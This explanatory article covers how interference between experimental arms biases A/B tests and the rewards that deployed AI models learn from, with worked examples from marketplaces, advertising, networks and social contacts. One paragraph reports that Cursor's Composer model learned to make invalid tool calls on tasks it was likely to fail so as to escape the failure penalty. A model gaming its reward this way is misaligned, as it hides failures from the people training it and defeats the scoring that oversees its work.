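# Interference between experimental arms and rewards learned from live deployment

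## Rewards from live deployment and the assumption behind them

Companies that run AI products increasingly train their models on what users do with them. This is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number for the result (the reward), and changes to get a higher number next time. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. For a chatbot, the policy is the model, which turns a prompt into a response, and the reward might come from a thumbs-up or the user copying the answer.

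Companies usually run an A/B test to find out whether a changed model does better. They give the new version to a random set of users, leave the rest on the current one, and compare the results. Each version is an arm of the test; the new one is usually called the treatment and the current one the control. A unit is whatever gets assigned to an arm, most often a user, though it can be a seller, a city or an hour. The comparison is valid only if the version one unit gets doesn't affect other units' outcomes. When it does, statisticians call the effect interference, or spillover. Interference can lead a company to launch a bad change, and when the test results are used to train the model, the error also affects the next update and the ones after it.

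### How a live outcome becomes a reward

In a training loop of this kind, the company serves a version of the model, records what users do, turns the record into a score, updates the model to raise the score, and tests the updated version against the old one.

Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, provides a clear example of the scoring step. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. A suggestion with probability p of acceptance then has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The policy therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

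Cursor updates the model with policy gradient methods. The model's outputs vary randomly, and the algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward ones less likely. This is mathematically valid only for outputs from the policy being trained, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new version to users to collect new data.

Cursor applies a similar loop to Composer, its model for carrying out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that starts with billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint (the saved state of the model's weights). Cursor turns these interactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights, and runs offline evaluations to catch regressions. If the scores hold up, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor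 can release several checkpoints in a day.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor has since trained Composer 2.5 and then, jointly with SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5, whose training data include a wide range of user interactions.

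In Meta's version of the loop, the rewards come from a second model trained on user feedback. Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart emoji, called a Love Reaction, on a response, but only about one response in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, therefore trained a reward model on a million past examples to estimate the probability that a response will get a Love Reaction. They had some evidence that the estimate was useful, because across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love Reactions measured in A/B tests.

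They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to the predicted Love Reaction. The weight was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version, while helpfulness stayed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each arm received at least a million prompts. Love Reactions were 9.7% more frequent in the moderate arm than in the baseline arm and 28% more frequent in the aggressive arm, but the absolute changes were small, from 0.1% of responses to 0.1097% and 0.128%. The aggressive version also scored markedly lower on helpfulness and began ending conversations with needless goodbyes.

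### What the comparison estimates

Statisticians describe the target of such a test using potential outcomes, which are the results each unit would have under each possible assignment. For units numbered 1 to n, Wᵢ is 1 if unit i gets the treatment and 0 if it gets the control. In the most general case, unit i's outcome depends on every unit's assignment, so its potential outcomes are Yᵢ(W₁, …, Wₙ).

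A company deciding whether to ship a new version to everybody wants to know the global treatment effect, which is the average outcome if everyone had the treatment minus the average if everyone had the control:

τ = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, …, 0)]

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Estimation for Total Treatment Effect Under Interference Using Aggregated Dyadic Data*, define the same quantity under the name total treatment effect. Nobody can observe it directly, because the same users cannot all have the new version and all have the old one over the same period. What a company can compute is the naive estimate, the average outcome in the treatment arm minus the average in the control arm. With n₁ units in treatment and n₀ in control, it is

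D = (1/n₁) Σ WᵢYᵢ − (1/n₀) Σ (1 − Wᵢ)Yᵢ

where Yᵢ is the outcome that unit i actually shows.

How units are assigned to arms can change the sign of an estimated effect. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment is harmful on average, with an effect of about −0.5. A "perfect doctor", who knows how each patient would respond, treats only those the treatment will not harm, and the naive estimate from this doctor's patients is about +2.17. A second doctor, who lacks this knowledge, flips a fair coin for each patient, and the estimate is −0.55. The coin flip is random assignment, which makes each unit's chance of treatment unrelated to its potential outcomes.

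Random assignment alone does not make D a good estimate of τ. The usual argument also needs the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, which Donald Rubin formulated in 1980. It has two parts:

- No interference: a unit's outcome does not depend on the assignments of other units.
- No hidden versions: "treatment" means one thing, and so does "control", at least as far as the outcome goes.

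If both parts hold, the naive estimate equals the global effect on average, and the proof takes only a few lines.

1. Unit i's outcome depends only on its own assignment, so it has just two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0), and the global effect becomes τ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ(1) − (1/n) Σ Yᵢ(0).
2. Every treated unit shows Yᵢ(1), so the treatment-arm average is (1/n₁) Σ WᵢYᵢ(1).
3. Random assignment gives each unit the same chance of treatment, n₁/n. Putting that chance in place of Wᵢ gives the expected treatment-arm average: (1/n₁) Σ (n₁/n)Yᵢ(1) = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ(1).
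4. By the same steps, the expected control-arm average is (1/n) Σ Yᵢ(0). Subtracting, E[D] = τ.

The equality holds on average over all the ways the coin flips could have fallen. The estimate from any single test differs from τ by chance, and the difference tends to shrink as the number of units grows. Without SUTVA, the first step of the argument fails because a treated user's outcome can depend on which version other users have. The test measures that outcome while some of them have the new version and some have the old, but the company wants to predict it when they all have the new one.

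The second part of SUTVA, that each treatment has only one version, gets less attention, but frequent updates make it harder to satisfy. Ding's example is smoking and lung cancer, where the type of cigarette may matter. In live training, a week-long test whose treatment arm moved through a dozen checkpoints would have a dozen treatments under one label. One way around this is to define the treatment as the updating procedure. *AIGQ* (2026), which describes a system that suggests search queries on the shopping site Taobao, does this in a ten-day A/B test of daily updates trained on clicks. The updates raised the click-through rate.

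### Interference and the errors it resembles

Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, say that one unit interferes with another if, under at least one possible assignment of units to arms, moving the first unit to the other arm would change the second unit's outcome. Flu shots are a textbook example, since a person is less likely to catch flu if a friend is vaccinated. On digital platforms, interference can arise from competition in a market or influence between people, the two forms that *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes. It can also arise when the algorithms in both arms learn from the same pool of data, as in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025).

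Plenty of other things can go wrong with a reward, and the remedies differ.

Confounding occurs when something that influences the outcome also influences who gets the treatment. Ding gives the example of a kidney stone study in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a small puncture in 83%. Surgery still did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). It looked worse overall because doctors had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. Random assignment removes confounding, but interference can still arise in a perfectly randomized experiment.

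Sampling noise is the luck of the draw. Meta's 9.7% gain is an increase of 0.0097 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0007 to 0.0187, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. With four times as many prompts the interval would be about half as wide. (It may be somewhat too narrow as it stands. Meta randomized users, while Han and colleagues calculated the interval as if every prompt were an independent trial, and prompts from the same person probably resemble each other.)

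In reward hacking, the policy raises its score without doing the job better. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty for failing. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures. The scoring rule created this loophole, which would have existed even with a single user.

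An ill-chosen metric doesn't track what the company cares about, even when it is measured correctly. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two models that draft emails and a metric that counts how often users copy the draft. Users copy 90% of both models' routine drafts, but they copy 70% of the second model's difficult drafts and only 30% of the first's. The second model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to come back with harder requests. As a result, its copy rate over two rounds is lower, at 81.1% against 86.7%. Because no user affects any other, an A/B test would measure both rates accurately, but a company that shipped the model with the higher rate would be shipping the weaker one.

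More data shrinks sampling noise but leaves interference where it was. Messaging makes a simple illustration. Suppose each user of an app has ten contacts, and a new writing assistant leads whoever has it to send one extra message a day. Suppose also that messages draw replies, so that a user whose contacts all have the assistant sends two more messages a day on top of that. In symbols,

Yᵢ = a + bWᵢ + csᵢ

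where a is the usual number of messages, sᵢ is the share of user i's contacts who have the assistant, b = 1 and c = 2. Giving the assistant to everyone adds b + c = 3 messages per person per day. In a test that splits users evenly, people in both arms have the assistant among about half their contacts. Both arms gain about one message a day from replies, and the subtraction cancels it. The expected naive estimate works out at b − c/(n − 1), which is 0.998 with a thousand users and 0.999998 with a million. The larger test is more precise, but it is precise about the wrong quantity: the answer settles at 1 and the company needed 3.

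Sävje and colleagues prove a much more general result. If the amount of interference in an experiment is limited, the standard estimators converge, as the sample grows, to the average effect of switching one unit's treatment while the rest of the experiment stays as it is. In the messaging example, this effect is 1. It is a meaningful number, and Sävje and colleagues point out that many older studies that wrongly assumed no interference can still be read as estimates of it. But a company about to switch everyone over needs the all-or-nothing effect, and under similar conditions no estimator is guaranteed to converge to that. The usual confidence intervals may also be off, because the standard formulas generally don't account for the precision lost to interference.

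The effect of interference on training depends on where the distorted number enters. Sometimes the reward is a comparison between versions, as when a company keeps an update because its arm did better, or uses past A/B tests to check a reward model. The error in the naive estimate then directly affects the decision. In other loops the reward is a score for each response, as in Tab, and interference can distort it even if there is no explicit comparison. Suppose the messaging company trained its assistant by scoring each response on how many messages its user sent that day. The score would include the user's replies that the contacts' assistants had prompted, but leave out the contacts' replies that the user's assistant had prompted. A policy gradient makes an output more likely when its own score is high, so it would give the assistant no credit for the contacts' replies, however many there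 were.

Nothing in Cursor's or Meta's figures indicates that interference affected them, but tests of language models generally assume that there is none. Li analyses the standard A/B test of two models, which uses the naive estimate, and assumes that conversations with different users are independent. Li notes in a footnote that this assumption can fail if users learn from each other, or if the model's response to one user depends on its earlier conversations with others.

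## Competition for shared supply

When a platform's stock is limited, an item taken by one user is unavailable to others. *Why marketplace experimentation is harder than it seems* (Blake and Coey, 2014) describes how this can bias an A/B test on eBay. Suppose a new search ranking steers buyers in the treatment arm towards a certain class of items. They buy more of those items, which leaves fewer for buyers in the control arm, who then buy less. Each item that goes to a treated buyer instead of a control buyer adds a sale to the treatment arm and removes one from the control arm, without changing eBay's total. That part of the measured gain would disappear if every buyer had the new ranking, because there would be no control buyers to take items from.

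Drivers can be the shared supply too. If a ride-hailing app gives some riders a feature that helps them request a car faster, those riders get the nearest drivers and everyone else waits longer. The feature then looks good partly because it made the control arm's service worse.

The error from interference can be as large as the true effect. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that interference among bidders put the estimate off by a factor of two in an eBay email marketing experiment studied by Blake and Coey. It also cites simulations that Andrey Fradkin published in 2019, in which a test of search and recommendation algorithms overstated the true effect by 50%. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, 2020) attributes just under a third of the naive estimate in an Airbnb fee experiment to interference.

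### A queue for one item

*Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) works out the error exactly for the smallest possible market, which has a single item to rent, such as a holiday cabin. In each short period, a customer arrives with probability λ and, if the cabin is free, books it with probability p. An occupied cabin becomes free in each period with probability μ. The treatment raises the booking probability from p to p + δ, and the company wants to know how many more bookings per period it would get if every customer had the treatment.

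Take λ = 2/3, μ = 1/3, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.06.

1. Let f be the share of periods in which the cabin is free. In the long run there are as many returns as bookings, so f × λp = (1 − f) × μ, which gives f = μ/(μ + λp). With no treatment, λp is 1/3 and the cabin is free half the time.
2. The number of bookings per period is f × λp, or 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.1667.
3. If every customer has the treatment, the booking probability is 0.56. The cabin is now free only 47.2% of the time, and bookings come to 0.1761 per period. The true effect is 0.1761 − 0.1667 = 0.0094.
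4. In an A/B test, a coin flip in each period decides whether an arriving customer gets the treatment. The average booking probability is 0.53, so the cabin is free 48.5% of the time. This figure is the same for both arms, because they share the cabin.
5. The treatment arm therefore makes 0.4854 × 2/3 × 0.56 = 0.1812 bookings per period, and the control arm makes 0.4854 × 2/3 × 0.50 = 0.1618. The naive estimate is the difference, 0.0194.

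The naive estimate is about twice the true effect, and the excess comes almost equally from the two arms. Treated customers book more often than they would if everyone were treated (0.1812 against 0.1761), because some of their competitors are less eager. Control customers book less often than they would if nobody were treated (0.1618 against 0.1667), because some of their competitors are more eager.

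The same steps give a general formula. The true effect is δλμ²/[(μ + λp)(μ + λ(p + δ))], and the naive estimate is δλμ/(μ + λ(p + δ/2)). When δ is small, dividing the second by the first gives

naive estimate / true effect ≈ (μ + λp)/μ = 1 + pλ/μ

so the error is about pλ/μ times the true effect. Here pλ/μ = 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is why the estimate comes out near double (the exact ratio is 2.06). The ratio is also 1/f, one divided by the share of time the cabin is free. If the cabin were free 90% of the time, the naive estimate would be only about 11% too high. If it were free 10% of the time, the estimate would be about ten times the truth, since nearly every extra booking would displace another one.

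An error of this size can make a losing change look profitable. Suppose the treatment costs the company the value of 0.015 bookings per period, perhaps because it involves a discount. According to the test, the company gains 0.0194 − 0.015 = 0.0044 per period, but it loses 0.015 − 0.0094 = 0.0056 once everyone has the treatment. A training loop that used the test result as its reward would reinforce the change.

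Scoring each customer separately would not help because, as with the messaging assistant, a booking's score would leave out its effect on other people, here the later customers who find the cabin taken. Farias and colleagues propose an estimator, Differences-in-Q's, that accounts for these later effects.

### Randomizing customers or listings

A marketplace has two sides, and a company can often choose which one to randomize. For example, a lodging site testing better photos can show the new photos for every property to half of the customers, or it can show every customer new photos for half of the properties and old photos for the rest. Johari and colleagues compare these two designs, which they call customer randomization and listing randomization.

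In their model, customers arrive one after another, look at some of the available listings, and book one or leave. A booked listing is unavailable for a while, then can be booked again. Customers choose by the standard multinomial logit rule. Each option, including not booking, has a weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options.

In a hypothetical example that shows where the errors come from, not booking has a weight of 1, and all the listings together have a weight of 1 with the old photos and 1.5 with the new ones.

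In a market with plenty of free listings and few customers, 1/(1 + 1) = 50% of customers book with the old photos and 1.5/(1 + 1.5) = 60% book with the new ones, so the true effect is 10 percentage points. Because there are enough listings that one customer's booking doesn't prevent another's, customer randomization measures this effect correctly, with treated customers booking 60% of the time and the others 50%.

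Randomizing by listing overstates the effect of the new photos, because treated and control listings compete for the same customers. The half of the listings with new photos have a combined weight of 0.75, and the other half have a combined weight of 0.5. Not booking has a weight of 1, so the total is 2.25. Customers book a treated listing 0.75/2.25 = 33.3% of the time and a control listing 0.5/2.25 = 22.2% of the time. Each arm holds half the listings, so the company doubles both figures to estimate the booking rate if all listings were in that arm. This gives 66.7% and 44.4%, a difference of 22 points, when the true difference is 10 points.

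When listings are very scarce, customer randomization becomes the biased design instead of listing randomization. Customers book each listing almost as soon as it comes free, whichever photos it has, so the true effect of better photos on bookings is close to zero. Listing randomization measures this correctly because treated and control listings fill equally fast. In customer randomization, treated customers are 1.5 times as likely as control customers to book a free listing they see, so they make 60% of the bookings and control customers make 40%. The photos therefore appear to raise bookings by half, when they have only changed which customers get the listings.

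Johari and colleagues prove the general result for many types of customer and listing. The bias of customer randomization goes to zero as customers become scarce relative to listings, and the bias of listing randomization goes to zero as listings become scarce relative to customers. In each case, the other design generally remains biased. The true effect also goes to zero as listings become scarce, so the error of listing randomization can still be a large percentage of the effect, even though it is small in bookings.

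They also prove that, in each extreme, the design that remains biased overstates the benefit if the treatment makes every listing more attractive to every type of customer. In every market they simulated between the extremes, both designs overstated the benefit of such treatments. A company that knows its change is of this kind can therefore treat the naive estimate as an upper limit on the benefit.

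Many markets lie between the extremes, where neither design works well. Johari and colleagues suggest randomizing customers and listings at the same time. The balance of supply and demand can also shift during a test, since a lodging site may be short of rooms in August and short of guests in November. Some changes can easily be randomized on only one side of the market. A ranking algorithm orders all the listings a customer sees, so there is no simple way to apply it to half of them.

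Sample size is a common argument for randomizing the larger side, but Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, show that doing so reduces sampling noise much less than the larger sample would suggest. With 100 cabins and 10,000 customers, randomizing customers gives a hundred times as many units. However many customers there are, though, they can make at most 100 bookings, so at least 9,900 of them contribute a zero. The noise depends on how those few bookings happen to fall between the arms.

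Their model is a market in which each customer books at most one listing, first come, first served, and a booked listing stays unavailable for the rest of the test. They let the market grow while the smaller side's share of it shrinks toward zero, and that share limits how large the treatment effect can be. Under fairly mild conditions, randomizing the smaller side makes the bias negligible compared with this limit, while randomizing the larger side can leave a bias of the same order as the limit. The variance from randomizing the smaller side is of the same order as that from randomizing the larger side, or smaller.

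If customers are scarce, the result requires that their preferences not concentrate on a few popular listings. If listings are scarce, it requires that nearly all of them find a customer whether or not they are treated. The result doesn't give a company an exact comparison for its own market, because two variances can be of the same order while one is several times the other. The theorems also concern markets where one side is much larger than the other, so they offer little guidance where the two sides are of similar size.

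### Advertising budgets

On an advertising platform, the scarce resource may be the advertisers' money. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) gives the example of an advertiser that has $100 to spend and pays $20 each time the platform shows its ad. The platform improves the algorithm that picks which members see the ad. If the advertiser was already spending the full $100, the new algorithm cannot raise revenue. But if the platform tests it on half of the members, and four of the five ads go to the treatment arm, the test shows $80 of revenue in treatment and $20 in control, even though the total is still $100.

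The bias can arise even if no budget runs out completely. A sensible advertiser with limited money will move its spending towards the members who respond best, so the treated members' advantage depends partly on the presence of untreated members who respond less well. Liu and colleagues compare this to a job market in which a college degree is worth most when few other applicants have one.

Randomizing advertisers' campaigns instead of the members can fail in a similar way. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) considers a test of two pacing strategies, the rules that control how fast a campaign spends its budget. Even if the old strategy can spend every budget in full, it appears to leave money unspent when tested against a more aggressive strategy, because the aggressive campaigns take some of the ad slots that the others would have bought.

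To measure the bias at LinkedIn, Liu and colleagues estimated the treatment effect without this competition. They randomly divided members into two groups and split each campaign's budget in proportion, so that money spent on one group could not reduce what was available for the other. One group then had the new version and the other had the old one. Compared with this budget-split design, ordinary tests on members typically gave "one to two times overestimation of the treatment effect", which, read literally, means estimates two to three times the true size. The benchmark assumes that a market with half the members and half the money behaves like the full one, which is more plausible with millions of members than with a few thousand.

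Budget splitting also becomes harder when a company wants to run many tests at once. *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024) describes an attempt to run separate tests in parallel submarkets. In 99 paired experiments, the results were close to those of ordinary budget splitting, but some bias remained because some advertisers buy in several submarkets, and their budgets connect those submarkets.

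Liu and colleagues explain how interference could reverse the sign of an effect, though they had not yet seen it happen. Suppose a change attracts $10 of spending to the treatment arm from campaigns that always exhaust their budgets, and loses $5 from campaigns with budget left over. The test shows a gain, even though the $10 would have been spent anyway and the $5 is a real loss.

### Network capacity and hidden benefits

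Internet connections compete for capacity much as customers compete for rooms. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in a laboratory with ten applications sharing a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Each application used one or two connections, and the software that sent their data divides a busy link roughly equally among connections.

If five applications use two connections each and five use one, each of the 15 connections gets about 0.67 gigabits per second. The applications with two connections get 1.33, twice as much as the others. This 100% advantage stays the same however many applications use two connections, as long as some use one. But if all ten switch to two, each of the 20 connections gets 0.5, and every application is back to its original 1 gigabit per second. Switching all ten also triples the percentage of data that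 is lost in transit and has to be resent. No A/B test detected this harm, because the losses were equally common in both arms.

In both the rental market and this experiment, the treatment looks good because it takes more of the shared resource. A treatment that takes less can look worse than it is. Spang and colleagues also tested pacing in the network sense, which means sending data in a smooth stream instead of bursts. In every mixture of the two methods, paced connections were 50% slower than unpaced ones and lost about as much data. When all connections used pacing, they were as fast as when none did and lost far less data, so a company relying on an A/B test would have rejected an improvement.

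Netflix found the same problem outside the laboratory. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, it capped the bitrate of its videos (the amount of data per second) to relieve congested networks, and the cap appeared to work. But when Netflix later tested the cap on a fraction of the traffic to a congested network, the capped sessions had 5% lower throughput (data arrived more slowly) and 5% longer delays.

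To find the real effect, Spang and colleagues used two very similar links between Netflix and one internet provider that both became congested at peak hours. In a baseline week with over five million sessions, throughput on the two links did not differ significantly. They then capped 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other for five days, covering about 14 million sessions.

Within each link, capped sessions again had about 5% lower throughput than uncapped ones. But throughput on the mostly capped link was 12% higher for capped sessions, and 16% higher for the few uncapped ones, than for uncapped sessions on the mostly uncapped link. The cap had freed capacity for everyone, and uncapped sessions could use more of it. Network delay showed a similar reversal. It was 5% and 12% higher for capped sessions in the two tests within links, but 24% lower in the comparison across links.

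Comparing 95% with 5% only approximates a full switch, and the experiment covered one location, which Netflix chose because its links were reliably congested. Where a link has spare capacity, sessions have little to compete for. The ordinary tests were fairly accurate for one metric, video bitrate, which fell by 33%, because the cap lowers a session's bitrate directly, whatever other sessions on the link are doing.

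An A/B test can miss a benefit completely. Suppose the treatment in the cabin example instead leaves the booking probability at 0.5 but shortens the average stay from three periods to two. If everyone has the treatment, the cabin is free more often and bookings rise from 0.167 to 0.2 per period, a gain of 20%. In a test, treated and control customers find the cabin free and book it equally often, so the expected naive estimate is zero. The same problem could arise with a language model running on a fixed set of processors. If a new version writes shorter answers, it frees processing time for both arms, so comparing how long users in each arm wait for an answer to start would miss much of the improvement.

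## Influence between people

One person's treatment can also affect another person through contact between them. If a social network gives some users a better writing tool, their friends read the resulting posts whether or not they have the tool themselves. Workers with an AI assistant share documents with colleagues who lack one. An applicant who gets an interview because of an AI-written cover letter may displace another applicant.

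Many of these spillovers are helpful. In *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing*, Basse and Airoldi (2017) cite earlier findings that people who adopt a product encourage their friends to adopt it, and that encouraging one person to vote raises turnout in the rest of the household. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* points out that people who write posts on LinkedIn respond to feedback from viewers in both arms. A feed ranking that draws more feedback from treated viewers therefore affects the writers too.

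Harmful spillovers tend to occur where people or places compete. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) mentions an urban renewal programme that draws capital away from neighbouring towns. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) describes the same problem in ride-hailing, where bonuses for driving in one zone can pull drivers out of neighbouring zones.

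### The linear case

Suppose a company tests an AI email assistant on a random half of its staff, and measures how many hours a week each person has left for other work. The model from the messaging example, where β was 1 and γ was 2, also fits here:

Yᵢ = α + βWᵢ + γsᵢ

where α is the number of hours when nobody has the assistant, and Wᵢ and sᵢ again stand for a person's own assignment and the treated share of that person's contacts. The global effect is β + γ.

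Suppose the assistant saves its user two hours of writing a week, so β = 2. If it writes short, clear emails, someone whose contacts all use it also saves three hours of reading, so γ = 3. If it pads every email with extra paragraphs, that person loses three hours, so γ = −3. In a half-and-half test, about half of each person's contacts use the assistant, whichever arm the person is in.

| | Short emails (γ = 3) | Padded emails (γ = −3) |
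|---|---|---|
| Treatment-arm average | α + 2 + 1.5 = α + 3.5 | α + 2 − 1.5 = α + 0.5 |
| Control-arm average | α + 1.5 | α − 1.5 |
| Naive estimate | 2 | 2 |
| Global effect | 5 | −1 |

The two tests give the same estimate. The company would undervalue the first assistant by three hours a week and roll out the second, which makes everyone lose an hour.

Treating fewer people doesn't fix the naive estimate. If 10% of the staff have the assistant, both arms gain or lose 0.3 hours through their contacts, and subtracting one arm from the other still cancels that change. When β is positive, the naive estimate has the wrong sign whenever γ is below −β.

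If γ is exactly −β, the treatment only moves benefits from one person to another. Job applications could come close to this. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) finds that callbacks rose for workers on a freelancing platform who had access to an AI tool for writing cover letters. According to the paper, this estimate combines a worker's own gain with any difference in how the changed market affected workers with and without the tool. If employers call back a fixed number of applicants, each extra callback for one worker means one fewer for another, and giving everyone the tool would leave the total unchanged.

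A company can estimate γ by varying the treated share between groups. In a randomized saturation design, the experimenter randomly assigns each group, such as an office, a share of people to treat, and then randomly picks those people. With the short-email assistant, people in the control arm would average α + 0.6 hours in offices where 20% of staff have it, and α + 2.4 hours where 80% do. Dividing the difference of 1.8 by the difference in share, 0.6, gives γ = 3. This works if people's contacts are all in their own office and the effect grows linearly with the treated share up to 100%. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, 2026) provides tests, valid even in small samples, for whether untreated people experience any spillover.

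### Exposure mappings

The linear model assumes that other people's assignments affect a person only through the treated share of that person's contacts. Aronow and Samii call such a summary an exposure mapping, a function that takes the full list of assignments and a person's own traits, such as a list of friends, and returns that person's exposure. The mapping is correct if any two lists of assignments that give a person the same exposure also give that person the same outcome.

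Without some such restriction there is far too much to learn. In a test with a thousand users, each user has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ potential outcomes, one for every way of assigning everybody, and the company observes one of them. For a user with ten contacts, different assumptions reduce the number as follows:

- If only the assignments of the user and the ten contacts matter, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 exposures.
- If only the user's own assignment and the number of treated contacts matter, there are 2 × 11 = 22.
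- If it only matters whether the user is treated and whether at least one contact is, there are four.

Basse and Airoldi define a more general form of interference limited to neighbours, in which a person's outcome depends on everyone within k steps in the network. When k = 1, these are the person's direct contacts, and k = 2 adds contacts of contacts.

A 2008 paper by Hudgens and Halloran, which Aronow and Samii build on, divides people into separate groups and assumes that people can affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. This assumption, called partial interference, may be reasonable for schools in different towns, but it is less plausible for a social network, where friendships rarely divide people into separate groups.

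Even with a correct mapping, a simple comparison of people with different exposures can mislead, because people with more friends are more likely to have a treated friend. Aronow and Samii correct for this by weighting each person by one divided by the probability of the exposure that person received. The experimenter can calculate this probability from the network and the assignment rule.

Simulations tested the weighting method on real friendship networks from 144 American school classes, with a tenth of the students treated. The outcome was the number of after-school activities, and the true effect of having a treated friend was about 0.5 activities. A simple comparison of averages overstated this effect by 0.42, because students with more friends also tended to do more activities. The weighted estimates were correct on average, but the weights can be very large. One student with 39 friends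 had a 0.00067 chance of being treated while none of those friends were, which gives a weight of about 1,500.

Aronow and Samii also applied the method to an anti-conflict programme in 56 American middle schools. Half of the schools hosted the programme, and in each of those schools half of the eligible students, chosen at random, took part. The outcome was whether students reported wearing a wristband that endorsed the programme's message. Almost no eligible students reported wearing one in schools without the programme. Taking part raised the proportion by about 30 percentage points. Among students who did not take part, having a friend who did raised it by 15 to 16 points.

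Comparing participants with non-participants within the host schools would have missed part of the effect. About 15% of non-participants with a participating friend wore the wristband, as did about 6% of those without one, though the latter figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between participants and non-participants would therefore have been between 15 and 24 percentage points, depending on how many non-participants had participating friends.

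The effect of an exposure differs from the effect of a launch. In the linear model in *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024), each treated contact adds a separate amount to a person's outcome. Comparing people who have exactly one treated contact with people who have no treated contacts measures one of these amounts, but a launch adds an amount for every contact.

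A mapping can also leave out a channel of influence. Aronow and Samii show that the weighted estimate then averages over the omitted influences as they occur in that experiment, and that average may differ after a launch. Kim and colleagues use the treated share of neighbouring zones as the exposure in their ride-hailing simulations, and warn that spillovers missing from the mapping can invalidate their method's protection against harmful choices.

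### Why some restriction is necessary

Basse and Airoldi prove that even a very large experiment needs assumptions about who affects whom. If any user may affect any other in any way, the outcomes under one assignment give no information about the outcomes under another. The global effect compares outcomes when everyone is in the treatment arm with outcomes when everyone is in the control arm, and an ordinary A/B test never uses either assignment. Without such assumptions, no estimator of the global effect is unbiased under a design that excludes both.

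Because independent coin flips can put everyone in the same arm, an unbiased estimator exists, but it is useless. It equals zero unless all the flips agree. If they do, it equals the average outcome multiplied by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of users, with a minus sign if everyone is in the control arm. With 20 users, the chance that all of them get the treatment is about one in a million, and the estimate would then be about a million times the average outcome.

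Adding users doesn't solve the problem. Consider an outcome between 0 and 1, such as whether a user returns the next week. For any estimator and any number of users, some pattern of potential outcomes makes the root-mean-square error at least 0.35. This holds whether users are assigned by independent coin flips or by a random split of a fixed size. A company could instead assign all users with a single coin flip, but it would then see only one of the two averages it needs to compare.

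If people are affected only by their direct contacts, an unbiased estimate is possible, but it can be very noisy. The estimator that Basse and Airoldi analyse uses only people who are in the same arm as all their contacts. If each user has ten contacts and a fair coin flip assigns each person to an arm, the chance that a user and all ten contacts get the treatment is 1 in 2,048. In a test with a million users, only about 490 would be in the treatment arm with all their contacts, and about 490 more would be in the control arm with all of theirs.

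Basse and Airoldi consider networks in which any two of n people are equally likely to be connected. They find that the expected variance of this estimator goes to zero as n grows if people average less than one contact each, but not if they average √n contacts or more (a thousand for a million users).

Assigning each cluster of connected users to a single arm means that more people share an arm with all their contacts. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes a sharing feature that significantly improved user retention in a test that assigned users by cluster, while a parallel test that assigned them individually gave a result that was hard to distinguish from noise.

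### What the naive estimate still measures

The impossibility result concerns the global effect, so it does not contradict what Sävje and colleagues showed about limited interference. When interference is limited, the naive estimate converges to the average effect of switching one person's treatment, which is β in the linear model, even if nobody knows who affects whom. They call this the expected average treatment effect because it averages over all the assignments the experiment could have produced.

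This average can depend on how many people the experiment treats. Suppose a note-sharing tool saves each user one hour a week, plus up to four more in proportion to the share of their contacts who also have it, and does nothing for people without it. The expected naive estimate is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 hours if 10% of people have the tool, and 3 hours if half do. If everyone has it, each person saves 5 hours a week.

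Two people are linked if at least one assignment affects both their outcomes. Interference must be limited so that, as the experiment grows, the average number of people linked to each person becomes a vanishing fraction of the sample. If each person's treatment affects at most ten others, that average is at most 11² = 121, and the error shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. A celebrity whose treatment affects every user would break the condition, because every outcome would then depend on the celebrity's assignment.

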